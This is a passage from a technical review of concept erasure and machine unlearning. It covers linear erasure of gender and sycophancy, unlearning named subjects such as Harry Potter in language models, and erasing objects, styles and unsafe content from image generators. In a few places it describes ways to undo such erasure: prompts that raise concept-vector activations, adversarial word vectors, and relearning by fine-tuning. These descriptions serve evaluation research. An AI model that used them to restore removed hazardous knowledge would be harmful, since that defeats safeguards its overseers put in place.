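Sycophancy was the easiest of the three concepts to erase. It needed only the two simple steps, and INLP alone left at most 0.6 points on the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Gender was the hardest. If abstract concepts were harder to erase, one would expect the reverse, since sycophancy depends on how an answer relates to a user's views, whereas a single pronoun can reveal gender. But three concepts are very few, and each had its own texts and control. Profession is closely tied to gender, which makes gender difficult to remove within the limits. It's also unclear how much accuracy the helpfulness control could have lost, because the results include the change in accuracy but not its starting value.

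### How far to trust the zeros

Some of the results at chance may be failures of the probe. After LEACE, the gender probe on Gemma-3-12B scored 53.9%, exactly what always guessing the same class would score. After LEACE plus the covariance step, it scored 60.6%. The added step can only remove information, so the first probe must have missed some information that remained after LEACE.

Such failures matter more because Avitan and colleagues chose the best round by its leakage on the test data. A method with 60 rounds has many opportunities for a probe to miss leakage by chance, while LEACE has only one. This can't explain all of MANCE++'s advantage, because AmbCE++ also ran for many rounds and did far worse. But true leakage is probably somewhat above the reported zeros. Avitan and colleagues also measured leakage with only one kind of small neural probe, and other kinds might detect more.

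Avitan and colleagues also conclude from AmbCE++ that the gains come from the manifold constraint. AmbCE++ follows the full gradient and uses a fixed λ of 29.31, the average in MANCE++. However, it also drops the cap on distance. At that λ, a vector whose component along the gradient is 0.01 moves about 0.3 units, and one whose component is 1 moves about 29. Some of the damage could therefore come from very large steps. Separating the two explanations would take a version that follows the full gradient but keeps the cap.

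The measured geometry only partly fits the hypothesis. Avitan and colleagues estimated the local dimension of the representations at 34 to 53 for the sycophancy data, far below the full dimension of the vectors, and at 365 to 461 for the gender data. They expect the manifold constraint to help less as the local dimension approaches the full dimension, but MANCE++ had its clearest advantage over Obliviator on the gender data.

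### Results for the forty facial attributes

When the controls were the five least correlated attributes, MANCE++ brought 39 of the 40 targets to chance within the 3-point limit. Obliviator stayed within the limit for 29 targets and brought all of them to chance. INLP brought 26 to chance within the limit, and LEACE brought 16.

This test is lenient because many of the control attributes are rare. For the target "male", the controls are narrow eyes, blurriness, straight hair, a receding hairline and pale skin. Always answering "no" is right about 90% of the time on average for these five, according to label counts in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022). An eraser could destroy a great deal of the representation before average control accuracy fell by three points, and Avitan and colleagues warn that erasing all of it would pass the test.

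Control attributes are harder to preserve when they are correlated with the target. With the five most correlated attributes as controls and the same limit, MANCE++ stayed within the limit for 34 targets and brought 28 to chance, while Obliviator brought 15 to chance and INLP brought 26. With a 1-point limit, INLP brought 26 targets to chance and MANCE++ brought 15, but INLP left more leakage on average because it barely erased the difficult attributes.

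The failures were mostly attributes that correlate strongly with another attribute. For five attributes (lipstick, heavy makeup, male, smiling and high cheekbones), the correlation with some other attribute is above 0.6. With related controls, MANCE++ erased none of these five, even at a 5-point limit. Of the other 35, it brought all but "attractive" to within one point of the constant guess.

"Male" shows why no better algorithm could have fixed this. Its correlation with wearing lipstick has a magnitude of 0.80. Given the attribute frequencies in *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction* (2018), that means about 81% of the women in CelebA wear lipstick and almost none of the men do. As in the earlier example of nurses and surgeons, perfect erasure of gender would force a lipstick classifier to answer "yes" equally often for women and men. The most accurate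 classifier under that constraint would answer "yes" for 81% of each group and be wrong for about a third of all the photographs. A probe could detect lipstick with about 93% accuracy even after LEACE was used to erase lipstick, so complete erasure of gender would lower accuracy on this control by at least 27 points. Even if the other four controls lost no accuracy, the average drop across all five would exceed the 5-point limit.

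He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, work out the cost for linear erasers. Let β be the difference between the share of women and the share of men who wear lipstick, and suppose that lipstick raises a linear classifier's score by d in both groups. Before the edit, women's average score is then βd higher than men's if nothing else separates the groups. A linear eraser must make the averages equal, so it lowers women's scores by βd relative to men's. A woman with lipstick now scores only (1 − β)d above a man without it. If scores within each group follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the classifier ranks such a pair correctly with probability

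$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,d}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 2σ and β = 0.7, this probability falls from 92% to 66%.

The shift also leaves gender visible among people who wear lipstick. Men in this group now score 0.7d higher than women, so anyone who knows who wears lipstick can use the score to guess gender. He and colleagues proved that when two concepts are associated, a linear eraser can hide one of them both in the whole population and within each group of the other only by destroying the linear signal for the other. They tested LEACE on 85 pairs of CelebA attributes in four image models, including CLIP. The losses they predicted from the unedited vectors tracked the losses they measured, and leakage within groups persisted in all four models. Their alternative, TC-LEACE, removes only the linear differences within groups. It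 keeps lipstick easier to detect, but lipstick itself can still be used to guess gender.

### Visible attributes and judgements

CelebA includes attributes that a viewer can point to, such as eyeglasses and hats, and others that require judgement, such as "attractive" and "young". Avitan and colleagues do not compare the two kinds. The comparison below is this report's interpretation of their results for single attributes, alongside figures on the labels from Wu and colleagues, who had two people label the same 1,000 photographs. Leakage is in percentage points, with a limit of 3, and "none" means that no round stayed within that limit.

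| Attribute | Share of the more common label | Disagreements per 1,000 images | Strongest correlation with another attribute | Leakage, LEACE | Leakage, MANCE++, unrelated controls | Leakage, MANCE++, related controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 95% | 3 | 0.24 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hat | 97% | 14 | 0.17 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mouth slightly open | 51% | 17 | 0.53 | 13.7 | −0.3 | 10.3 |
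| Lipstick | 52% | 133 | 0.82 | 40.0 | −0.3 | 35.0 |
| Smiling | 50% | 141 | 0.69 | 30.3 | 0.0 | none |
| Young | 74% | 169 | 0.42 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Attractive | 56% | 377 | 0.51 | 15.3 | −0.3 | none |

The rows other than the four attributes named above undermine the idea that abstract concepts are harder to erase. Lipstick and smiling are plainly visible, but LEACE left two to three times as much of them as of "attractive". Taken alone, the four attributes seem to support the idea, since LEACE left almost nothing of eyeglasses and hats but more than ten points of "young" and "attractive".

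How common each attribute is explains much of the difference. If 97% of people wear no hat, a perfect hat probe beats always guessing the more common label by only three points, while a perfect probe for "attractive" can beat it by 44. In *Deep Imbalanced Learning for Face Recognition and Attribute Prediction*, the eight most evenly split attributes in CelebA are "attractive", mouth slightly open, smiling, lipstick, high cheekbones, male, heavy makeup and wavy hair. LEACE left more of these eight than of any other attribute.

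Dividing the leakage after LEACE by the largest possible leakage changes the order of the attributes. By this rough measure, a bit over half of the possible leakage remained for eyeglasses, about 40% for "young", a third for "attractive" and more than 80% for lipstick. These shares are unreliable for rare attributes, because each test used only 300 photographs and the eyeglasses figure is based on only eight of them. They also don't account for how well a probe could detect each attribute before the edit, as a proper comparison must.

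Inconsistent labels also affect the measured leakage of judgements such as "attractive". Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed about attractiveness in 377 of 1,000 photographs. In CelebA itself, the "attractive" label differed in 482 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate images, compared with 12 pairs for hats. A probe can't reliably predict inconsistent labels, so the leakage of "attractive" probably looks smaller than it would with better ones. Some visible attributes are poorly labelled too. About 43% of the photographs labelled as bald in CelebA do not show a bald person by Wu and colleagues' standard.

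"Attractive" remains the best candidate for an effect of abstractness. Among the attributes with no correlation above 0.6, it was the only one that MANCE++ could not erase with related controls at the 5-point limit. MANCE++ did erase several visible attributes with slightly stronger correlations, such as having a goatee or sideburns. But few people in CelebA have goatees or sideburns, while "attractive" splits the photographs almost evenly and has correlations of at least 0.42 with four of its five controls (lipstick, heavy makeup, male and young). One attribute with these other differences is not enough to tell whether abstractness made it harder to erase.

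## Harry Potter and other named subjects: erasing knowledge from weights

Harry Potter is a single character, which puts him at the bottom of the taxonomy in the opening table, but erasing him is different from erasing gender or baldness. Gender is a label, and an eraser can hide it by making the representations of women and men alike. A language model has learned many linked facts about Harry Potter, such as that his best friends are Ron and Hermione, that J.K. Rowling wrote the books, and that Draco Malfoy's father is called Lucius. Even if a probe could no longer detect whether a text is about Harry Potter, the model might still answer questions about Malfoy's father. Researchers therefore try to change the model's weights so that it no longer produces these facts, which they usually call unlearning.

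Researchers test this kind of erasure mainly by asking the model questions. A wrong answer could mean that the model has lost the fact or only that it has stopped saying it.

### Looking for the facts in the weights

Each layer of a language model contains a small neural network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

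$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \;=\; \sum_i a_i(x)\,v_i .$$

The vectors v_i are part of the weights, and a_i(x) measures how strongly the current representation x activates each one. Multiplying a vector by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens shows what the vector contributes. The highest-scoring tokens often share a topic. For one vector in Llama 2, they include "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

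Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, built a benchmark called ConceptVectors from vectors of this kind. They searched two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and OLMo, each with 352,256 candidate vectors. After discarding 30% with a simple score, they had GPT-4 rate how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector expressed one concept, then checked the highest-rated ones by hand. This left 375 vectors, and they tested each by adding random noise to it. They kept the 285 for which the noise substantially changed the model's answers about that concept while its answers about five other concepts stayed similar.

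They then applied existing unlearning methods, such as training a model to assign lower probability to Wikipedia articles about the subject. The edited models stopped producing the information, but their concept vectors hardly changed. Prompts designed to get around the unlearning worked by raising the activations a_i, which brought the intact vectors back into use. Directly damaging a concept vector removed the knowledge it held and made such prompts less effective.

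These results cover only favourable cases. Hong and colleagues deliberately chose concrete, specific concepts, and they acknowledge that some concepts may have no vector of their own. They also left out the early layers, where the vectors tended to express general themes such as Italian culture or grammatical categories such as plural verbs. The benchmark therefore can't show whether abstract concepts are more scattered across the weights than concrete ones.

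### Training a model to write like a novice

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, use the model itself to decide which words reveal knowledge of a subject. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), compares the next words the model predicts when told that an expert wrote the text with those it predicts when told that a novice did. The training target for each possible next word w is

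$$P_{\text{erased}}(w) \;\propto\; P(w)\left(\frac{P(w \mid \text{novice})}{P(w \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta},$$

where P(w) is the original model's probability and η sets the strength of the erasure. Suppose the text so far is "Harry's best friend is", and the model considers only three names. It gives Ron 60% and Tom and Sam 20% each. With the expert prompt, Ron gets 80% and the others 10% each; with the novice prompt, Ron gets 20% and the others 40% each. If η is 1, the formula multiplies Ron's probability by a quarter and the others' by four. After rescaling, Ron has about 9% and Tom and Sam about 46% each.

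ELM trains the model towards these targets on texts about the subject and towards its original predictions on other texts. It uses low-rank updates, which can change each weight matrix along only a few directions. It works best when applied to early layers. Smaller models also need extra training to keep their writing fluent.

Gandikota and colleagues test for innocence (the model no longer shows the knowledge) and specificity (its other abilities survive), which correspond roughly to low leakage and high surgicality. They also test for seamlessness, meaning that the model still writes fluently when asked about the erased subject. They measure this by how well a second language model predicts the text.

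Their main targets were knowledge of biosecurity and cybersecurity that could help someone cause harm, which are much broader subjects than Harry Potter. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%, fell from 71.3% to 32.2% for biosecurity and from 46.7% to 27.2% for cybersecurity. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell only from 63.7% to 61.6%.

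The main comparison was with RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains a model to turn its representations of texts on the subject into random vectors. On the same Llama model, RMU left biosecurity accuracy at 46.2% and reduced MMLU to 56.5%. On an older model, Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU erased about equally well, but RMU left the model's text much less fluent. ELM also reduced biosecurity accuracy to about 33% on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which did not need the extra fluency training.

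ELM's target specifies only what the model should write, so training could meet it by either destroying the expert knowledge or teaching the model not to use it.

### Editing the features of one subject

PISCES, from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, edits the MLP vectors directly. A single vector often mixes several topics, so deleting it would damage other knowledge. PISCES first separates the topics with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction, or feature, ideally corresponds to one topic. The method then has four steps:

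1. Choose two to five tokens that are typical of the subject, such as "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens" for Greek culture, and add similar tokens automatically.
2. Find features whose highest- or lowest-scoring tokens include several of these, and discard by hand any that also cover other topics. One rejected feature for Greek culture listed Italians, Spaniards and Egyptians.
3. Select the MLP vectors in which one of the remaining features is strong, compared with its maximum across all MLP vectors in the layer.
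4. Set that feature to a negative value in each selected vector, and put the rebuilt vector back into the model.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven subjects, one at a time, from Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both released in 2024. For each subject, they asked 50 questions that required written answers. They also asked about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* after erasing Harry Potter. To measure how thoroughly the knowledge had been erased, they fine-tuned the edited model on texts about the subject and asked the questions again. They had removed sentences containing the answers from these texts, so most of the recovered answers must have come from knowledge still in the weights.

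The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what the unedited model achieved, averaged over the eleven subjects.

| Model | Method | Erased subject | Similar subjects | General knowledge (MMLU) | Erased subject after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
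| | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES's headline figure of 7.7% is not clearly better than RMU's 8.3%, since each has a margin of error of about three points. PISCES has a clear advantage only after relearning. Llama regained all its lost accuracy after ELM and nearly all after RMU, but reached only about two thirds of its original accuracy after PISCES.

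Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested MEMIT, which edits a given list of facts in the weights. Erasing a whole subject this way requires listing every fact about it stored in the model. On Gemma, MEMIT erased the subjects nearly as well as PISCES but also cut accuracy on similar subjects by more than 60%.

An edited model does not always respond that it doesn't know the answer. After being edited with PISCES, Gemma answered that Draco Malfoy's father is called Lionel, instead of Lucius. After being edited with ELM, it responded to the same question as if it were a joke.

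### Editing the words themselves

All these methods leave the token embeddings unchanged. These are the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. The embedding of "Hogwarts" may already contain a good deal of information about Harry Potter, which could help a model relearn what it lost elsewhere. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* therefore proposes EMBER (embedding erasure), an add-on step for other methods.

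EMBER collects the tokens in 300 sentences about the subject and 300 unrelated ones, then approximates each token's embedding as a sum of shared directions:

$$e_t \;\approx\; \sum_i Y_{i,t}\,z_i .$$

Each direction z_i may contribute to only 1% of the tokens, which pushes the directions towards narrow topics. EMBER keeps those that are much stronger in tokens found only in the texts about the subject, and a language model checks that the tokens fit. It then subtracts the chosen directions from the tokens concerned:

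$$e_t \;\leftarrow\; e_t - \delta \sum_{i \in F} Y_{i,t}\,z_i .$$

F is the set of chosen directions, and δ is the strength of the edit. For Harry Potter, the method found a direction shared by names such as "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "Hermione". It changed at most 0.14% of any model's vocabulary.

The experiments used the same two models as PISCES and 18 subjects, including World War II, heroin and artificial intelligence. They combined EMBER with RMU and with CRISP, which fine-tunes a model to suppress sparse-autoencoder features that are active on the subject. They also combined EMBER with SNMF, which finds directions in the MLP's activity and projects them out of its weights, much as earlier researchers projected gender out of word vectors. The table shows average accuracy on Llama in percent.

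| Method | Erased subject, four options | Erased subject, written answers | Similar subjects, written answers | Four options after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 84.4 | 67.1 | 79.3 | – |
| RMU | 22.8 | 4.2 | 44.9 | 70 |
| RMU + EMBER | 22.2 | 8.1 | 56.4 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 4.8 | 43.4 | 76 |
| CRISP + EMBER | 26.9 | 10.8 | 56.0 | 52 |
| SNMF + EMBER | 29.1 | 6.7 | 56.1 | 35 |

On Llama, adding EMBER to RMU cut accuracy after relearning by 33%, from 70% to 47%. The improvement looks larger when measured against the 25% accuracy expected from guessing. After relearning, Llama had about three quarters of its original advantage over guessing with RMU alone, and a little over a third with RMU and EMBER. The reductions on Gemma were smaller, at 16% for RMU and 24% for CRISP.

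Adding EMBER to RMU or CRISP preserved more knowledge of similar subjects, but the model also wrote more correct answers about the erased subject. The direction of the edit mattered. EMBER alone reduced Llama's accuracy on four-option questions to 45.8%, while adding random noise to the same tokens left it at 76.9%.

Some words belong to both the erased subject and other topics. After one combined edit against Harry Potter, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry but could no longer identify the main character in the books. After an edit to erase Valentine's Day, Llama could still describe the scent of a rose but fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Such breakdowns mostly involved words closely tied to the erased subject, and also occurred with methods that did not edit embeddings.

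In the same experiments, the gap between accuracy on written answers and on multiple choice was widest for PISCES. On eight of the subjects, PISCES reduced Gemma's accuracy on written answers from 62% to 6.5%, but accuracy on four-option multiple choice fell only from 74.2% to 60.5%, so the model evidently retained much of the knowledge.

### Narrow and broad subjects

A single book series might be easier to erase than a country or a civilisation, because it involves fewer facts and they are less entangled with the rest of the world. The best available comparison is the PISCES results for single subjects on Gemma. The last three columns give accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's.

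| Subject | Features removed | Erased subject | Similar subjects | Erased subject after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Rome | 4 | 2.7 | 76.7 | 40.5 |
| Golf | 9 | 3.8 | 85.3 | 76.9 |
| Harry Potter | 5 | 4.5 | 78.5 | 31.8 |
| Guns | 17 | 8.0 | 64.5 | 52.0 |
| Gambling | 8 | 10.0 | 88.8 | 26.6 |
| Republic of Ireland | 6 | 10.7 | 88.6 | 67.8 |
| Baseball | 13 | 13.6 | 94.4 | 77.2 |
| Cannabis | 13 | 20.5 | 62.5 | 29.4 |
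| Culture of Greece | 8 | 27.2 | 88.3 | 68.1 |
| Uranium | 7 | 36.8 | 91.8 | 42.1 |
| Pornography | 5 | 40.0 | 95.6 | 53.3 |

A subject's breadth does not predict how hard it is to erase. Harry Potter was easy to erase and pornography was hard, as expected, but Ancient Rome, which covers centuries of history, had the lowest score after erasure, and uranium, a single chemical element, had the second highest. Small differences between scores mean little, because one answer out of 50 changes a score by at least two points.

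Gur-Arieh and colleagues attribute much of the variation to the features that the autoencoder happened to find. The features for uranium all represented nuclear topics in general rather than uranium specifically, and the features for pornography did not match their subject either. Across the eleven subjects, closer matches between features and subject went with lower remaining accuracy (a correlation of −0.72), but this correlation depends on uranium and pornography and disappears among the other nine. Editing more features tended to do more damage to general knowledge, but Ancient Rome needed fewer features than golf.

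The researchers also chose the strength of the edit separately for each subject, to best balance erasure against damage. Erasing uranium or pornography preserved over 90% of the accuracy on similar subjects, while erasing cannabis or guns preserved less than two thirds. The subjects might therefore rank differently if compared at equal damage.

The ranking also changes after relearning. Golf seemed almost gone at first, but 77% of the original accuracy came back, compared with 32% for Harry Potter. Perhaps a model can infer rules and terms from other texts about golf, but not that Malfoy's father is called Lucius. But Ireland, where many of the facts are also names, returned to 68%.

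*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* reports accuracies only as averages, so they don't show whether World War II was harder to erase than Harry Potter. It does list how many candidate features the SNMF method found for each subject. In Gemma's MLP layers, the method found 15 features for Harry Potter, 15 for World War II, 46 for baseball and six for the Republic of Ireland, based on the tokens that activate them. These counts don't measure how hard a subject is to erase, and they don't suggest that broad subjects are spread across more features.

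### Whether a subject can be removed at all

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people confuse two aims of unlearning, removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the influence of particular training data, and the standard way to do it is to retrain the model without them. Suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely. Removal suits a discrete item such as one document, but not a pattern that a model has learned from many examples, such as "Spiderman" or how to synthesise a toxic molecule, because there is no clear set of data to delete.

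Their example is an image generator. Deleting every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from its training data would leave photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, and the generator might still combine what it had learned elsewhere into something that looks like Spiderman. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue would remove far more than intended. Suppression can at least target the general idea, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

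Much of the evidence on named subjects fits this argument. Most methods Hong and colleagues tested left the concept vectors almost intact, and Llama recovered nearly everything after ELM or RMU. PISCES also has the boundary problem, since a person has to choose the typical tokens and decide which features belong to the subject. With uranium, the available features could not separate the element from nuclear topics in general.

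PISCES and EMBER are harder to classify. Bogen and colleagues count any method that modifies a trained model to change its outputs as suppression. But PISCES and EMBER edit the places where some of the information seems to be, and less of it returns after relearning, so they probably destroy part of it. They also go further than deletion requires. Setting a feature to zero would remove it, but the PISCES experiments set features to between −4 and −50 times their highest value. In EMBER, δ = 1 subtracts exactly what the method found, but on Llama the erasure kept getting stronger until δ reached about 50 to 100. Weights edited this strongly may steer the model away from the subject, which is closer to suppression.

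A direct test would compare an edited model with one trained from scratch without any text about Harry Potter. None of these experiments did that, so it is unclear what a model trained without that text would score. Some correct answers might be guesses, in which case a score of zero would be the wrong goal.

The argument also does not separate concrete concepts from abstract ones. Spiderman is an individual, just like Harry Potter, and both are hard to remove from training data because a model learns about them from many sources. Named subjects do, however, have distinctive words. PISCES and EMBER both use words like "Hogwarts" to find what to edit. Sarcasm has no comparable vocabulary, so it is not clear how either method would find what to edit for it.

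## Objects, styles and violence in image generators

Researchers have erased objects, artists' styles and violent content from image generators, a wider range of concepts than they have erased from language models. Most of the results below come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available model from 2022. Like other text-to-image diffusion models, it starts with random noise and removes it gradually, over about 50 steps. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which the model's cross-attention layers use to steer each step towards a picture that fits the prompt.

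Researchers can stop an image generator from drawing dogs by changing its weights so that the word "dog" no longer steers it towards dogs, or so that pictures of dogs are unlikely whatever the prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) calls the first approach guidance-based avoidance and the second destruction-based removal. Unified concept editing (UCE) uses avoidance, calculating new cross-attention weights that make the model treat "dog" as some other word. Gradient ascent is closer to destruction, because it trains the model to give pictures of dogs a lower probability.

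When the prompt named the erased concept, a classifier found it in only 4.4% of images after UCE and 0.6% after gradient ascent, averaged over ten objects and three art styles. Lu and colleagues then searched for an artificial word vector that would bring the concept back. With this vector as the prompt, the concept appeared in 71.2% of images after UCE and still only 0.6% after gradient ascent. But gradient ascent also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the model drew correctly only 52.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% after UCE.

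The two categories are not clear-cut. Against STEREO, a method trained to resist such searches, the artificial word vector succeeded only 6.3% of the time. But the erased concept appeared in 21.2% of images when the unedited model ran the first ten steps and the edited one finished the picture. Even after gradient ascent, adding extra noise at each step sometimes recovered a church that the search for a word vector had missed.

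### Names and descriptions

*EMMA* covers 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 brand logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. Its erasure score is the percentage of images in which a classifier does not find the erased concept. The prompts either name the concept or describe it without naming it, for example by mentioning a loyal companion with a wagging tail instead of a dog.

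The table gives scores for named concepts and for one-sentence descriptions. ESD and MACE, like UCE, redirect the concept's name to something else, while CA and FMN fine-tune the model in many small steps. FMN has its own baseline because it edits Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Domain and prompt | Unedited 1.4 | CA | ESD | UCE | MACE | Unedited 2.1 | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, named | 5.7 | 16.5 | 89.7 | 82.6 | 98.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
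| Objects, described | 29.3 | 25.7 | 67.6 | 78.0 | 76.4 | 26.7 | 25.9 |
| Celebrities, named | 10.3 | 71.0 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 97.3 | 9.5 | 22.0 |
| Celebrities, described | 96.0 | 90.7 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 92.9 | 85.7 |
| Art styles, named | 32.2 | 86.4 | 98.3 | 95.3 | 96.4 | 47.5 | 76.2 |
| Art styles, described | 81.4 | 86.5 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 88.4 | 80.3 | 86.6 |
| Unsafe content, named | 47.1 | 59.5 | 80.5 | 62.4 | 81.4 | 66.2 | 66.7 |
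| Unsafe content, described | 75.3 | 77.9 | 83.0 | 78.2 | 79.1 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| Logos, named | 57.3 | 72.7 | 90.1 | 93.6 | 89.8 | 57.2 | 75.8 |
| Logos, described | 80.0 | 80.4 | 85.3 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 80.6 | 85.0 |

*EMMA* concludes that unsafe content is the hardest domain to erase. Its scores support this for named concepts with ESD, UCE and MACE, but objects were hardest with CA and FMN. All five methods also scored lower on described objects than on described unsafe content.

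The raw scores are also hard to compare across domains, because the unedited models already fail to draw many of the concepts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 96.0 on described celebrities without any erasure, because it can't draw the right person from a description. A fairer measure is the share of a concept's original appearances that the edit removes. The unedited model produced unsafe content in 52.9% of images when the prompt named it, and MACE reduced this to 18.6%, removing about 65% of the appearances.

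By this measure, ESD, UCE and MACE removed 29–65% of named unsafe content and at least 76% of every other kind of named concept. When concepts were described in one sentence, the methods removed 12–31% of the unsafe content, 27–35% of the logos, 38–65% of the art styles and 54–69% of the objects. Unsafe content was therefore the hardest to remove overall, but described logos were almost as hard, even though a logo is a visible thing with a fixed design.

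Some of the differences may come from how the methods were set up. UCE redirected objects to a broader category, such as "cat" to "animal", and a model asked for an animal may well draw a cat. MACE redirected them to "sky", which probably helped it score higher on named objects. The object classifier was also less reliable on images from edited models. In a check on four objects, its overlap with human labels fell from 0.97 for the unedited model to about 0.68 for three edited ones.

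### "Car", "red car" and "vehicle"

Erasing "car" should also erase red cars, and erasing "vehicle" should erase cars. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* with 79 objects in 11 broad categories. They combined each object with sizes, colours and materials to make 64 prompts, from "chair" to "small red wooden chair", and applied four editing methods, including UCE and MACE.

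In one example, a model with "car" erased still drew a red car. On average, erasing an object reduced the share of images containing it, across all its prompts, from 93% to between 23% and 34%. The object appeared more often when the prompt differed more from the erased name, for example by including more attributes.

The edits also made the model worse at drawing other concepts. It drew them correctly in 92% of images before the edits and in 53–67% afterwards, and the concepts closest to the erased one were affected most. Erasing "cup" reduced the share of correct wine glass images from 91% to 41–47%. Erasing "red car" made the model draw a white bus when asked for a red one.

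Erasing an object could also move its attributes to another object. Given a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant, a model with "couch" erased drew the plant in blue. Across many such pairs, the attribute appeared on the other object in 35% of images before erasure and in 52–61% afterwards.

Erasing a broad category had much less effect. After "vehicle" was erased, 92–95% of images from prompts for particular vehicles still showed one, compared with 96% before. The results for furniture and food were similar. Erasing "kitchen" had a larger effect, reducing the share of images with kitchen objects from 95% to 59–66%. Repeat tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 gave nearly the same figures.

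These results suggest that concepts higher in a taxonomy are harder to erase, but the prompts differ in wording as well as in level. The prompt "red car" contains the erased word "car", whereas the prompt "car" does not contain the word "vehicle" when that is the concept erased. A method that mainly changes what a word refers to would therefore produce the same pattern even if the model stored broad and narrow categories in the same way.

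Saha and colleagues found that erasing all 63 variants of "couch" one after another suppressed couches more effectively than erasing them all at once. This might also work better for broader categories, but they tested variants of a single object, so it's unclear whether erasing cars, buses and bicycles in turn would remove vehicles in general.

### How much similar concepts suffer

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, a benchmark built around concepts that resemble the erased one. Under its criteria, erasing "cat" should also erase "kitten" but not "tiger". The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier recognised the requested concept, averaged over ten objects and 15 artists.

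| Method | Erased object | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |

Styles are easy to erase by name, but hard to erase without harming other styles. Every method did more damage to similar artists than to similar objects. *EMMA* shows the same contrast, with ESD lowering the share of correct images from 94.5% to 74.6% for similar objects and from 68.7% to 20.0% for similar art styles.

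A style is arguably more abstract than a cat, because it belongs to the whole picture rather than any one part. The damage may also have a simpler cause. Monet and Pissarro painted similar scenes with similar brushwork, so a model would have trouble separating them even if style were not abstract.

Explicitly protecting related concepts brings back the erased one. When Amara and colleagues erased cats and set the editing method to preserve tigers and panthers, the edited model's pictures of those two animals improved, though distortions remained. As they added more protected animals, cats began to reappear.

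Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that no editing method can escape this trade-off. They measure the overlap κ between concepts, the share of a target's region in representation space that other concepts also occupy. Under certain assumptions, they prove that

$$\gamma \;\ge\; \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}.$$

Here ε is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the erased concept, and γ limits how far the edit moves the representations of other concepts on average. L is the maximum rate at which the probability of drawing a concept can change as its representation moves. To erase a concept thoroughly, an edit must move its representations at least a certain distance, which also moves other concepts where their regions overlap with the erased one.

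The estimated overlap was 0.89 for "dog", 0.81 for "horse" and 0.27 for "castle". With the same ε and L, the minimum disturbance is therefore about 3.3 times as large for "dog" as for "castle". In the experiments, STEREO scored 32.0 for preserving the neighbours of "castle" and 1.8 for those of "dog". None of the thirteen methods tested combined strong erasure with good preservation of neighbours.

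The choice of neighbours weakens this evidence. The neighbours of "dog" include "puppy" and "labrador", and those of "horse" include "foal" and "mare". Someone who wants to erase dogs presumably wants to erase puppies too, so part of what Wang and colleagues count as damage is successful erasure. "Mare" alone gives "horse" an overlap of 0.78, adding "pony" raises it to 0.81, and five more neighbours leave it unchanged. The high overlap for animals may therefore largely come from neighbours that are kinds of the animal being erased.

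The overlap also depends on the model. In SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, the text encoder's vectors overlapped for nine of ten concepts. In FLUX, another image generator, the vectors from the T5 text encoder showed no measurable overlap for the five targets tested. Erasure in FLUX still damaged neighbouring concepts, so the entanglement can arise after the text encoder.

### Why violence is hard to erase

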